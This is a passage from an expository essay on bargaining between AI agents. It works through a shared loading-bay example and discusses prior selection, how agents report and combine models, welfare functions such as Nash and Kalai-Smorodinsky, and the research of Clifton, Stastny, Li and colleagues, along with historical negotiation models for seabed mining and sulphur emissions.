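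With records of 1,000 passes and 300 jams, the two estimates would be 30.0% and 29.8%, too close to argue about. But for untried arrangements, each firm relies on its prior. The firms may also disagree about what causes a jam. If firm 1 blames crowding and firm 2 blames badly stacked pallets, they will predict different results from a policy that reduces crowding, even if both models fit the past equally well.

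### The prior selection problem

The parties will find it harder to agree on beliefs about each other than on beliefs about pallets. Game theorists usually model private information as a Bayesian game, in which each player knows some things the others don't, such as its own payoffs, and assigns probabilities to what it doesn't know. The standard solution assumes that all players start from the same probabilities, called a common prior. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, argues that we should not expect separately developed AI agents to have a common prior unless somebody coordinates them. Many priors are reasonable, and an agent's "beliefs" may be a complicated property of a neural network that nobody chose directly. He calls this the prior selection problem.

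In his example, one agent, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target, and threatens serious harm if the Target refuses. Some Threateners are committed to carrying out the threat and others are not, and the Target cannot tell which kind it faces. Suppose the Target loses 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat is carried out (these figures are invented). The Target should then give in if it thinks the chance that the Threatener is committed is above 20%.

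Suppose the Threatener is committed to carrying out any threat it makes, and believes that the Target puts the chance of this commitment at 30%. It expects the Target to give in, so it makes the threat. But the Target puts the chance at 10% and refuses, so the Threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If they had shared a figure of 10%, the Threatener would have known that the threat would fail and would not have made it. If they had shared a figure of 30%, the Target would have paid, so a common prior prevents the threat from being carried out but does not prevent extortion.

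The agents cannot agree on a model just by averaging the probabilities they report, because the Target would gain by understating its own. Clifton suggests that the developers agree beforehand on a measure of how well a probability fits the data both sides have seen. In a dispute, the agents would adopt whichever probability fits best. Both can compute the fit from shared data, so the result does not depend on reports that either could falsify. The developers still have to agree on the measure and on which data count, but they may find this easier before they know whom each choice will favour.

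In the comments on *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, one reader objected that the problem is only a special case of not knowing everything about the other player. The reader argued that developers who could coordinate fully might as well deploy one agent instead of two. Another commenter replied that parties may be able to coordinate on only a few things, and can know a good deal about each other and still clash. The two firms are in this position and can agree on a model of one bay without merging their businesses.

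However, agreement can take much longer when the parties try to agree on more. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies how long agents need to reach agreement under minimal assumptions, which do not include a common prior. Its main result gives an upper bound on that time, which grows in proportion to the number of tasks they must agree about, even if the agents are fully rational and have unlimited computing power. The paper also proves that no method can make agreement fast when the number of tasks is exponentially large. A yard described by 30 yes-or-no conditions has about a billion possible states, so the firms would do better to try to agree on the ten figures in their table than on every possible state.

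### Reporting models and combining them

In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) proposed a way for two agents to build a common model out of their private ones. Each agent reports a model of the situation, which may differ from the one it really holds. Each then accepts or rejects the other's report. If both accept, they combine the reports by an agreed method, such as averaging, and apply an agreed solution to the result, such as the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. If either rejects, both follow the policies they would otherwise have followed.

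Clifton illustrates this with a noisy version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. Each wants to drive on while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. In the noisy version, each agent sees the payoffs with a small random error. If agent $i$'s error $\epsilon_i$ is positive, the total payoff seems highest to that agent when agent 1 drives on and agent 2 swerves. If the error is negative, the reverse seems best. By default, each agent plays its part in whichever of these two equilibria looks better given the payoffs it sees.

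The agents crash if agent 1's error is positive and agent 2's is negative, because each then thinks it is the one that should drive on. This happens a quarter of the time. Another quarter of the time, both swerve, which is harmless but not what either intended.

Under collaborative game specification, the agents report what they saw before they act. Agent $i$ can shift its report by an amount $\delta_i$ in its own favour, so agent 1 shifts upwards and agent 2 downwards. They go ahead only if

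$$|\epsilon_1 + \delta_1 - \epsilon_2 - \delta_2| < 8\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the errors. If the reports differ by $8\sigma$ or more, the agents refuse and use their default policies. Otherwise they average the reported payoffs and play the best equilibrium of the averaged game. Both then work from the same numbers, so they cannot crash.

The developers choose the distortions when they train the agents. With $\sigma = 0.5$, Clifton ran 1,000 replicates and let each developer choose among distortions of 0, $\sigma/3$, $2\sigma/3$ and $\sigma$. Exactly one of the sixteen combinations was a Nash equilibrium between the developers. He presents this only as an illustration, and calls the idea of developers playing an equilibrium "a massive idealization".

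### Why honest agents sometimes have to refuse

If an agent accepted every report, its counterpart could exaggerate without consequence. Refusing reports that differ too much from the agent's own evidence makes exaggeration risky. But honest reports also differ from that evidence by chance, so any cutoff strict enough to catch exaggeration will sometimes reject an honest report.

Clifton says he arrived at $8\sigma$ by "fiddling around" and expects real training to include a search for the best cutoff. This cutoff seems too loose to deter exaggeration. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, two agents that both exaggerate by the maximum would refuse each other about once in 90,000 games. Each developer should then choose the maximum, since exaggerating helps its agent and carries no penalty. The agents still avoid crashes because the two exaggerations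 cancel in the average, not because of the refusals.

The table below shows the effect of a stricter cutoff, assuming normally distributed errors and the payoffs for ordinary Chicken in Clifton's research agenda. Each driver gets 1 for driving on while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other drives on, 0 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash.

| Rule | Crashes if both are honest | Agent 1's average payoff if both are honest | Crashes if only agent 1 exaggerates, by $\sigma$ | Agent 1's average payoff if only it exaggerates |
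|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reports, default policies only | 25% | −2.50 | – | – |
| Refuse at a difference of $2\sigma$ or more | 7% | −0.72 | 18% | −1.44 |
| Refuse at a difference of $8\sigma$ or more | almost none | 0 | almost none | +0.52 |

With the loose cutoff, a lone exaggerator gets its way in 76% of games instead of 50%. With the strict cutoff, exaggerating doubles its losses, but honest agents also refuse each other in 16% of games. They refuse when their reports are very different, which means they disagree about who should drive on, and the default policies are likely to crash in exactly those games.

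Clifton draws the same conclusion about this simple version of the method in general. The agents will sometimes fail to agree on a common model, because keeping each other honest requires them to refuse some of the time. If they could verify each other's reports, they could refuse less often.

### Clifton's objections to his own proposal

Agreeing on a model does not guarantee peace, because the best solution of the agreed model may include conflict. In some games, a party fights in equilibrium because it cannot prove how strong it is, or because it cannot trust the other side to keep a promise once the balance of power has shifted. A shared mistake can also be dangerous. In Clifton's example, two parties who underestimate how often their sensors will falsely report a nuclear launch might agree to put their weapons on sensitive triggers, wrongly believing that they will almost never fire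 them.

Clifton also worries about side effects of the training. To take part, an agent has to learn to write down an explicit model of the world and a utility function (a numerical statement of its preferences), and to choose what maximises that function. It might start using these skills outside bargaining. AI safety researchers have long worried about systems that single-mindedly maximise a utility function, so the training could make an agent better at bargaining but more dangerous elsewhere. Clifton therefore wants any such training to preserve the agent's existing safety properties. For example, an agent built to care only about the near future should stay that way.

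The most basic objection is that the developers still have to coordinate, though on less than before. They have to choose reporting rules, cutoffs and ways of combining models, and these choices form a game with many equilibria. If one developer's agents average payoffs and the other's average probabilities, the agents may not be able to combine their models. The analysis also assumes that both developers train on the same range of environments and that their agents meet the same range after deployment, which Clifton calls extremely unrealistic.

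Agreeing on a model is also difficult in practice, because a model of a real dispute could be enormously complicated, while the payoffs of Chicken fit in a table with four cells. Clifton suggests extracting a model from the behaviour of an agent that already plays well, and testing different reporting rules in a simulator. Both ideas would need very reliable tools, since a party could hide a distortion far more easily in a large model than in a four-cell table.

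### What a lie is worth at the loading bay

Firm 1's true disagreement value is 20 a day and firm 2's is 10. With these figures, the Nash formula picks option B, which gives firm 1 a value of 70 and firm 2 a value of 50. But only firm 1 really knows how well it would manage without an agreement. Suppose it claims a disagreement value $x$ instead of 20. The two leading options then score

$$\text{A: } (100-x)(30-10) \qquad \text{B: } (70-x)(50-10).$$

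The scores are equal at $x = 40$, and option A wins above that. At a claim of 45, for instance, A scores 1,100 and B scores 1,000. Firm 1 gains because the formula treats it as needing the agreement less.

If firm 2 believes the claim, firm 1 gets 100 instead of 70, a gain of 30. If firm 2 refuses and the talks collapse, firm 1 gets 20 instead of 70, a loss of 50. With a probability $q$ of refusal, the lie pays if

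$$30(1-q) > 50q, \quad \text{that is, if } q < 37.5\%.$$

Firm 1 can also reach option A by lying about the yard. It might say that sharing the bay will cause long delays for its robots, so B and C are worth only 55 a day to it. A then scores 1,600, ahead of 1,540 for C and 1,400 for B. Firm 2 might find this lie harder to spot, because it looks like a technical opinion about traffic.

Firm 2 is also tempted to exaggerate. If it claims a disagreement value of 47 while firm 1 is honest, the formula picks D, and firm 2 gets 80 instead of 50. If firm 1 claims 41 and firm 2 claims 47, the formula picks C, and firm 1 is worse off than if both had told the truth. If each firm expects the other to exaggerate and raises its own claim further, say to 65 and 52, no option appears to beat the disagreement point for both. The talks then fail, although all four options would have helped both firms.

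To discourage firm 1 from lying about fleet 1's disagreement value, firm 2 could refuse any claim too far above its own estimate. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimate is. The most tempting lie is a claim just above 40, because it is the smallest one that changes the result. If firm 2's errors are normally distributed and average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points, refusing claims more than 24 points above its estimate is enough to make that lie unprofitable. Firm 2 would then wrongly refuse less than 1% of honest claims. If the standard deviation is 20 points, firm 2 needs a similar cutoff but would wrongly refuse about 12% of honest claims.

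Firm 2 also has to be willing to carry out its refusals. Once firm 1 has made its claim and insists on A, firm 2 can accept and get 30 points a day or refuse and get 10. Firm 1 may expect firm 2 to give in, whatever it has said, because it would lose 20 points a day by refusing. The rule deters firm 1 only if firm 1 knows that firm 2 has bound itself to the rule beforehand. An agent that a firm has programmed to refuse may be more convincing than a manager with a daily target to meet.

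### Verification, third parties and joint models

Proof can replace some of the refusals that would otherwise be needed. Suppose firm 1 can show records of what its fleet earned before the talks. If its disagreement value really were 45, it would want to show them, so if it withholds them, firm 2 can conclude that the true figure is lower. A firm with a fairly high figure then wants to show its records too, to avoid being taken for one with a lower figure, and the same reasoning continues down to the lowest figures. Firm 2 can therefore treat any claim without proof as false.

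This argument requires firm 2 to know that the records exist and are complete. If firm 1 could choose which weeks to show, it would show the good ones. Past earnings are also only a first estimate of the disagreement value. And firm 1 may have honest reasons to keep the records private, for example because they contain customers' names or prices that it would not want a rival to see.

A trusted third party can inspect each firm's books without showing them to the other, just as the host of a shared simulator can keep each firm's agent private. This protects secrecy but doesn't ensure that the firms report honestly. If firm 1 reports a disagreement value of 45, the model will base its answer on 45 even if that figure is false. The third party therefore needs a right to audit, and firms willing to let an auditor into their warehouses have already made some progress towards an agreement.

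Alternatively, the firms can build the model together. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, expect three benefits from this: the parties discuss how the system works instead of repeating their positions, they discover their own unrealistic assumptions, and they learn to work together. These are reasoned expectations, and the paper states that it does not rest on research findings. Joint building would probably help most with disagreements like the one about jammed pallets, where each firm knows something the other doesn't. It would help less with private payoffs, since a firm can give a false figure in a workshop just as it can in a report.

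When each side brings its own model to a negotiation, they spend as much effort attacking each other's models as seeking a settlement, according to Samarasan's *Negotiation as Discovery and Design* (1990). This has been called "the battle of the printout". Leaving the model to technical experts does not reliably prevent it, because experts look after their side's interests too. Samarasan argues that a model can help if all parties accept its use, understand it at some level, and feel that the process belongs to them. He proposes that the negotiators build a simple model themselves and link it to a detailed one built by specialists, so that they can search for promising settlements in the simple model and check them in the detailed one.

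The firms could combine these remedies by building the traffic model together, letting an auditor confirm each firm's earnings, and fixing the rules for testing the model before anyone sees which option comes out ahead. The rules need to come before the results because once firm 1 knows that slightly slower robots would change the choice from B to A, it has a reason to look for evidence that its robots are slow.

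### The seabed mining model

Human negotiators have tried something similar. In the 1970s, states at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea argued over how much mining companies should pay for the right to collect metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor. No company had mined them commercially, so nobody knew what a mine would earn. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, built a computer model of the technology and economics of such a mine.

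The best-known account is in Roger Fisher and William Ury's handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981). India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted no initial fee. The model indicated that a fee this large, due years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible. It also indicated that companies could afford some fee, which American negotiators who had relied mostly on mining industry figures had not known. Both sides changed their positions.

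Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examined this and three other negotiations. He concluded that a model can help if it appears independent and credible. The parties can test proposals on it, and a convincing analysis can let a negotiator move from an entrenched position without seeming to concede to an opponent. But he found that a model may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values or ideologies clash.

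The treaty's later history supports his caution. The United States declined to sign it in 1982, largely because it objected to the rules for seabed mining, and a 1994 agreement set aside the detailed financial terms before any company had mined under them. The model had helped the negotiators agree on payments, but many of the American objections were about who should control the seabed. Nyhart and Samarasan say the model "helped to bring consensus", which is fair as a description of the talks, though Nyhart was describing his own project.

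When states returned to the question of payments decades later, they had several models. DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) describes an African, a Chinese, a German and an MIT model. The African model assumed a cobalt price nearly 30% above the next highest, apparently because of a recent price spike that had since faded. The Chinese model supported a royalty of no more than 2%. The MIT model calculated royalties at a different stage between raw nodules and finished metal than the other three did. The modellers therefore disagreed about prices and what the industry would look like even before anyone argued about fairness.

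The International Seabed Authority, the body that regulates this mining, had commissioned the new MIT model. MIT (2022) compared all four models, so the MIT modellers were also judging their own model's rivals. They could not inspect the German model and had to work from a published report and the German economics ministry's answers to their questions. In March 2020, the Authority also asked for comments on the assumptions behind its financial analysis. Kirchain, Roth and colleagues (2020) reviewed these comments in *Report to the International Seabed Authority* before updating their work. In the 1970s, a university's reputation did much to make one model acceptable, but by 2020 the modellers had to get each assumption accepted separately.

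### The model behind the 1994 sulphur protocol

European governments used a common model to decide how far each country should cut the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain. An earlier treaty, signed in Helsinki in 1985, had required every party to cut its emissions by 30%. A uniform cut was simple but wasteful, because a tonne of sulphur does far more damage where the wind carries it to sensitive lakes and forests, and some countries can remove it much more cheaply than others.

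The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute near Vienna, built a model called RAINS. It calculated where each country's sulphur emissions would land, compared the result with what local ecosystems could tolerate, and included the cost of reducing emissions. It could then search for the cheapest set of national cuts that met a chosen environmental target.

Several things made the model acceptable. The institute had members from both sides of the Cold War. The calculations of how sulphur travels came from a monitoring programme that the governments already ran together. Governments also supplied and checked much of the data about their own countries, which gave them a stake in the model but also a chance to skew the figures.

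The negotiators started from a target of closing 60% of the gap between existing sulphur deposition and the tolerable level. The protocol they signed in Oslo in 1994 set a different limit for each country, which they could hardly have justified without a model like RAINS. But several governments promised smaller cuts than the model's solution required. They had accepted RAINS as a basis for discussion and kept the right to depart from its results.

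This is a weaker kind of acceptance than Clifton's procedure requires, in which the parties deploy whatever joint policy scores highest. Modelling was also easier in the two human cases, because mines, winds and power stations don't change their behaviour to influence a negotiation. A model of the loading bay has to include the agents themselves, and one of them may have been trained by a firm that gains if the model is wrong.

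The governments also had years to study the models, and officials could question the people who built them. AI agents that bargain for themselves might have to accept a model in seconds. They could test thousands of variations in that time and find an error that a human team would miss, but each agent would also learn from the search which assumptions to dispute to get a better deal. Their main advantage is that a firm can hand over an agent's code for inspection, whereas a government could not let its rivals examine its negotiators' private beliefs.

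## Choosing a joint policy from the simulated values

Once the firms accept one table of values, they choose a row from it by agreeing on a welfare function. Clifton lists four candidates.

### Four welfare functions

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the firms' gains over the disagreement point. Let $g_1^*$ and $g_2^*$ be their ideal gains, the most each could gain under any option on the list.

| Welfare function | What it looks for | Principle |
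|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Largest $V_1 + V_2$ | Create as much value as possible in total |
| Nash | Largest $g_1 \times g_2$ | Balance the total against the division |
| Egalitarian | Largest $\min(g_1, g_2)$ | Help whichever party gains less |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $g_1/g_2 = g_1^*/g_2^*$ | Give each party the same share of its ideal gain |

The Nash product is zero if either party gains nothing. Adding a point to the smaller gain raises the product more than adding a point to the larger one, so the product favours equal division but does not require it.

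The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule needs some adjustment when there are only a few options. At the loading bay, firm 1's ideal gain is 80 (under A) and firm 2's is 70 (under D), so the required ratio of their gains is about 1.14. The ratio is 1.25 under B and 0.98 under C, and no option matches the required ratio exactly. Clifton's formula scores every option that misses the ratio at minus infinity, so it would reject all four. Stastny and colleagues instead choose the option whose ratio is closest to the required one. Here that is B, but in other cases the answer can depend on which party's gain is the numerator. A safer version calculates the share of its ideal gain that each party gets, and picks the option whose smaller share is largest.

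| | A | B | C | D | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains (firm 1, firm 2) | 80, 20 | 50, 40 | 43, 44 | 10, 70 | |
| Sum of values | 130 | 120 | 117 | 110 | A |
| Product of gains | 1,600 | 2,000 | 1,892 | 700 | B |
| Smaller gain | 20 | 40 | 43 | 10 | C |
| Smaller share of ideal gain | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.538 | 0.125 | B |

Firm 1 can therefore argue for the utilitarian function and firm 2 for the egalitarian one.

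Firm 2 would like D best, but none of the functions picks it. No impartial function could, where "impartial" means that swapping the parties' names makes no difference. If the firms swapped places under A, they would get 30 and 100, which is as good for Firm 1 as the 30 and 80 they get under D, and better for Firm 2. An impartial function must therefore rank A above D. Stastny and colleagues make the same point with a game in which one equilibrium gives the players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11. Welfare functions can rule out options like D even when the parties disagree about which function to use.

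### How the choice responds to changes in the table

All four functions are impartial, and none picks an option if another is better for both parties. They differ in other properties, which hold in full only when the parties can also use lotteries over the options.

| Welfare function | Unaffected by the units a party uses | Unaffected by removing an option it did not pick | Nobody loses when options improve |
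|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | No |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Partly |

Units matter because the firms' payoffs may not be comparable. If firm 2 reports its values in a currency that doubles all its numbers, the utilitarian function switches from A to D, and the egalitarian one from C to B. The Nash product doubles for every option, so that function still selects B, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky shares don't change. Comparing the firms' gains is fairly natural if both count profit in dollars, but much harder if one party wants profit and the other wants clean air.

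Removing an option can change the Kalai-Smorodinsky result because that option may have set a party's ideal gain. If the firms remove A, firm 1's ideal gain drops from 80 to 50, and the function selects C instead of B. Firm 1 therefore has a reason to keep A on the list even if it knows firm 2 would never accept it.

The last column concerns resource monotonicity, which the Nash function lacks. If firm 2's value under C rose from 54 to 57, the product for C would rise to 2,021 and the function would pick C. Firm 1 would then get 63 instead of 70, although no option had become worse for anyone.

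Clifton says the Kalai-Smorodinsky function has this property, but it has only a narrower version, in which improving what one party can get never hurts that party but can still hurt the other. If firm 2's value under D rose from 80 to 110, firm 2's ideal gain would be 100, and the function would pick C. Firm 1 would again lose 7 points a day, this time because D improved, even though nobody uses D.

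The Nash function is the only one that is impartial, never selects an outcome when another is better for both parties, and has both properties in the first two columns, provided the set of available payoffs is convex. (A set is convex if it contains every average of its members, as it does when parties can use lotteries.) Clifton also notes that it matches a model in which two parties take turns making offers. As the parties become more patient, their equilibrium agreement approaches the Nash solution. These are good reasons to start from the Nash function, but a party that cares most about the worse-off side can reasonably reject them.

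### What lotteries would change

So far, the firms have had to pick one option and keep to it. If they could alternate between options, or draw one at random each morning, they could do better than B or C by mixing A and D. Tossing a fair coin between A and D gives each firm an average gain of 45, which beats the 43 and 44 they get under C. Using A on four days in seven and D on the other three gives average gains of 50 and 41.4, which beats B.

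The welfare functions would then differ only in how often they give fleet 1 priority. This would be 50% of days under the egalitarian function, 55% under Kalai-Smorodinsky, 63% under Nash and 100% under the utilitarian function. The Nash product would rise from 2,000 to about 2,083.

This makes the dispute easier to settle, because the firms can agree on any figure between 50% and 100% instead of choosing between fixed packages. But it only works if priority in the yard can change overnight. Assume that at this bay each change would mean repainting lanes and moving the charging points, so the firms need a single arrangement.

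### Setting the disagreement point

Every function except the utilitarian one also depends on the disagreement point. The figures used so far, 20 and 10, are what the fleets now earn without an agreement. The firms could instead set this point using one of Clifton's two methods, the security value or the result of independent learning.

Suppose fleet 2 has a small side door through which it can always earn 2 a day, while fleet 1 would earn nothing if fleet 2 blocked the entrance. Suppose also that when both fleets learn in the simulator, fleet 1's heavier robots learn to push in and fleet 2's learn to keep away, so that they earn 30 and 2. (These figures are invented too.)

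| Method | Disagreement values | Nash picks | Kalai-Smorodinsky picks | Egalitarian picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present earnings | 20, 10 | B | B | C |
| Security values | 0, 2 | B | C | C |
| Independent learning | 30, 2 | A | B | B |

Security values favour the party that the other can hurt least, here the firm with the side door. Independent learning favours the party whose agent does best when the agents compete without coordinating. Each firm can therefore present its preferred method as neutral.

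Security values are easier to define because they don't depend on a particular learning algorithm, but they allow for more spite than most businesses would show. Independent learning is more realistic, but the result can depend on who wrote the learning algorithm. A firm that expects the simulated result to count has a reason to submit a more aggressive fleet. Unlike a firm that lies about its disagreement value, this firm really would do well without an agreement, so an auditor would find nothing false.

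Present earnings are harder to manipulate on short notice, so they are probably the best choice where they exist, but two new systems that have never met would have none.

### Finding a Nash solution among many policies

With four options, the firms can calculate every score by hand. Real agents have far too many possible policies for that. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, use a method called policy-space response oracles, which builds up a table of policies in rounds:

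1. Give each player one starting policy, such as acting at random.
2. Simulate every combination of the policies found so far, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. Assign a probability to each combination in the table.
4. For each player, train a new policy that does as well as possible against the other players' policies, drawn with those probabilities. Add it to the table and go back to step 2.

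Researchers have tried many rules for step 3. Li and colleagues add one that maximises the Nash product. The product is awkward to maximise directly, because a method that only ever moves uphill can get stuck below the highest point. They therefore maximise its logarithm,

$$f(x) = \sum_i \log\left(u_i(x) - d_i\right),$$

where $x$ is the list of probabilities and $u_i(x)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff. This function has its maximum in the same place, and it is concave, so an uphill path can't end on a lesser peak. At each step, the algorithm moves $x$ in the direction in which $f$ rises fastest. The new numbers may be negative or fail to add up to 1, so the algorithm replaces them with the nearest valid list of probabilities. The name for this is projected gradient ascent.

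Li and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the best $f$ found within $t$ steps falls short of the maximum by at most

$$\frac{u_{\max}\, N \sqrt{|\Pi|}}{\kappa\sqrt{t+1}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of players, $|\Pi|$ the number of joint policies, $u_{\max}$ the largest payoff, and $\kappa$ the smallest gain that any player gets from any joint policy. For the loading bay this comes to $40/\sqrt{t+1}$, so guaranteeing a product within 1% of the best would take 16 million steps. A computer can do these quickly, and would probably need far fewer in practice. For the same accuracy, the guaranteed number of steps grows in proportion to the number of joint policies.

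The proof assumes that every player does better under any joint policy in the table than with no agreement. A table filled by a search will often break this assumption, because some pairs of policies will jam the entrance all day.

Step 4 is a bigger limitation for the firms because it trains each new policy to do well for its own player, which fills the table with selfish responses. The Nash step then finds the best mixture of the policies in the table, but a more cooperative pair that would suit both firms better may never be added. The mixture is a lottery over joint policies, so the players need a shared random signal to carry it out. It also doesn't have to be an equilibrium. Li and colleagues tested variants that use the Nash product only to choose among correlated equilibria, in which no player can gain by ignoring the shared signal.

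They compared these rules in Colored Trails, a game in which two players each offer to trade coloured chips with a third, who can accept one offer. The players then spend their chips to move towards a flag. The rule that maximised the Nash product over all joint policies came closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes. Rules based on the Nash product took five of the top six places.

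### Negotiating with people in Deal or No Deal

Li and colleagues also tested agents against people. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for each kind of item, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. They take turns proposing a division, for at most ten turns, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

An agent in this game doesn't know its partner's values. Before making an offer, most of Li and colleagues' agents use a neural network to guess those values, then simulate how the negotiation might continue. The researchers trained over 100 such agents and selected four: the two that won the most points for themselves, the one with the highest combined score for both sides, and the one with the most equal results. They added a fifth agent that learned by playing itself and didn't simulate during the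 game.

The researchers recruited 346 people online and paid them for each point. Of these, 129 played the agents in 547 games. People also played 483 games with each other.

| Agent | Person's average points | Agent's average points | Average of both | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 | 38.1 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 | 28.1 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 33.1 |
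| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 | 41.4 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 | 44.2 |

People playing each other averaged 6.93 points (a Nash score of about 48) and reached a deal in all but one game. The agents reached a deal in 96% of their games. Only the fair agent produced a total comparable to two people's, and its human partners got most of the benefit. An overseer who cared only about its own points would have deployed the independent learner, although the two agents' margins of error overlap.

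When the fair and cooperative agents simulated a negotiation, they judged each possible ending by the Nash product, which is the product of the two players' points. The second competitive agent counted only its own points. But none of the five agents was trained with the new Nash rule in step 3. The experiment therefore provides some support for the Nash product as a target for planning, but little evidence about using it to build the table of policies. The support is also limited because Li and colleagues selected these two agents for being cooperative and fair.

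The cooperative agent had a Nash score of 44.5 when it played other agents and 41.4 when it played people. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have learned conventions that only the agents shared. An agent that reaches good agreements with its training partners may therefore do worse with others.

### When two agents use different welfare functions

If the firms can't agree on a welfare function, each might train its fleet on the one it prefers. Stastny and colleagues call the resulting conflict normative disagreement.

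They studied it in a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky. The players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach has the largest total, Stravinsky has the largest minimum, and a coin toss between them, worth 3 and 1.5 on average, has the largest product. In the ordinary version of the game, every impartial function selects the coin toss.

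The agents learned with a variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an algorithm that trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish a partner who departs from the first. Some agents used the utilitarian function, which is the total payoff, while others used an "inequity-averse" function, which subtracts a penalty for unequal payoffs from that total.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft of the work, gives the exact results. Utilitarian agents paired from different training runs averaged 3.87 and 0.97, close to the ideal 4 and 1. Inequity-averse agents got 2 each. When a utilitarian agent met an inequity-averse one, both got exactly zero because each kept going to its own concert.

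Choosing the same function did not always lead to the same behaviour. Some training runs with the utilitarian function settled on Stravinsky, and the researchers discarded those policies. Two firms that agree on a function would therefore still have to check what their agents learned from it.

Agents can also disagree when no one has chosen a welfare function. The researchers tried a second algorithm, LOLA, in which each agent takes account of how its own learning affects the other's. Some training runs ended with both players always choosing Bach, some with both always choosing Stravinsky, and some with the players alternating between the two. Partners from the same run averaged payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34, but partners from different runs averaged only 1.30 and 0.70. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, partners from different runs cooperated without trouble because the game has only one cooperative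 outcome.

Mismatched welfare functions do not always cause failure. Stastny and colleagues also used a grid game in which two players must step on a coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it. Each player can also take a different coin alone. The utilitarian policy is always to collect the shared coin, while the inequity-averse policy sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take its own coin. On a scale where 1 is the best result under some welfare function and 0 is a breakdown, mismatched agents scored 0.12 with the functions assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. The likely reason is that each agent insists on the rule that favours it in the first case, and is more generous than its partner requires in the second.

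The loading bay could work in the same way. Suppose A and C are both equilibria because the fleets punish deviations. If fleet 2 plays its part in C, fleet 1 can't get more than 63, because otherwise C would not be an equilibrium. If fleet 1 plays its part in A, fleet 2 can't get more than 30 for the same reason. So if each fleet insists on the function that favours it, the firms get at most 63 and 30, and both would be better off with B. They could get much less if each fleet mistook the other's behaviour for a deviation and punished it, which happened between some agents in the coin game.

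If fleet 1 instead plays its part in C and fleet 2 plays its part in A, the limits rise to 100 and 54. Stastny and colleagues state the stricter limit for both pairings, but their argument seems to support it only for the pairing in which each side insists on the policy it prefers.

### Agents that accept several welfare functions

One remedy is to give an agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one and draws again from the list if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that a difference in welfare functions can't explain. Stastny and colleagues call such policies norm-adaptive.

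In the coin game, making the inequity-averse partner flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69, and two flexible agents scored 0.91. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common. Longer lists would slow the search. If both agents draw at random from the same two functions, half of their attempts match, but with ten functions only one in ten does. Agents with long lists should therefore start with the functions their partners are most likely to use.

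A partner can exploit a player's flexibility. The draft shows this with a protocol in which the players announce their lists before they act and then draw a function at random from the overlap. If the lists don't overlap, each player uses its own default policy. The payoffs to player 1 and player 2 are as follows.

| Player 1's list | Player 2 lists utilitarian | Player 2 lists inequity-averse | Player 2 lists both |
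|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Inequity-averse | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players list both functions, player 1 gets 3 on average and player 2 gets 1.5. But player 1 could then raise its payoff to 4 by listing only the utilitarian function, and player 2 could raise its payoff to 2 by listing only the inequity-averse one. If both list only their preferred function, they get nothing, so the overseers' choice of lists has become a game of Chicken.

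Suppose each player expects the other either to be flexible and list both functions, or to be stubborn and list only the one it prefers. According to the table, each player then does better by being flexible if it thinks the chance of a stubborn partner is above one third. Against a flexible partner, player 1 gets 3 by listing both functions and 4 by listing only its preferred one. This is an exception to Stastny and colleagues' claim that replacing one function with a list that includes it never leaves either player worse off, though the claim does hold against a stubborn partner. In a pure coordination game, flexibility has no downside, since neither player minds which option they settle on.

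At the loading bay, firm 1 might list the utilitarian and Nash functions, and firm 2 the egalitarian and Nash functions. They would then settle on Nash and deploy B. This is more promising than leaving the fleets to discover each other's principles after deployment, because if the lists don't overlap, the firms have to hold another meeting rather than lose a day's deliveries.

Stastny and colleagues tested only two functions and wrote the switching procedure by hand. Their agents also shared the same correct model, which included each other's rewards. Agents with different models would have more to disagree about, and might find it harder to tell whether a partner was cheating or had different principles.

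### Bargaining over strategies directly

Instead of using a welfare function, the parties could bargain over what each of them will do. Attanasi, García-Gallego and colleagues (2015), in *Bargaining over Strategies of Non-Cooperative Games*, analyse a procedure in which each player proposes only their own strategy. One player announces a strategy, and her counterpart replies with his. She can then confirm hers, which ends the bargaining with that pair of strategies, or announce a different one. If she changes hers, he can confirm his earlier reply or change it, and so on.

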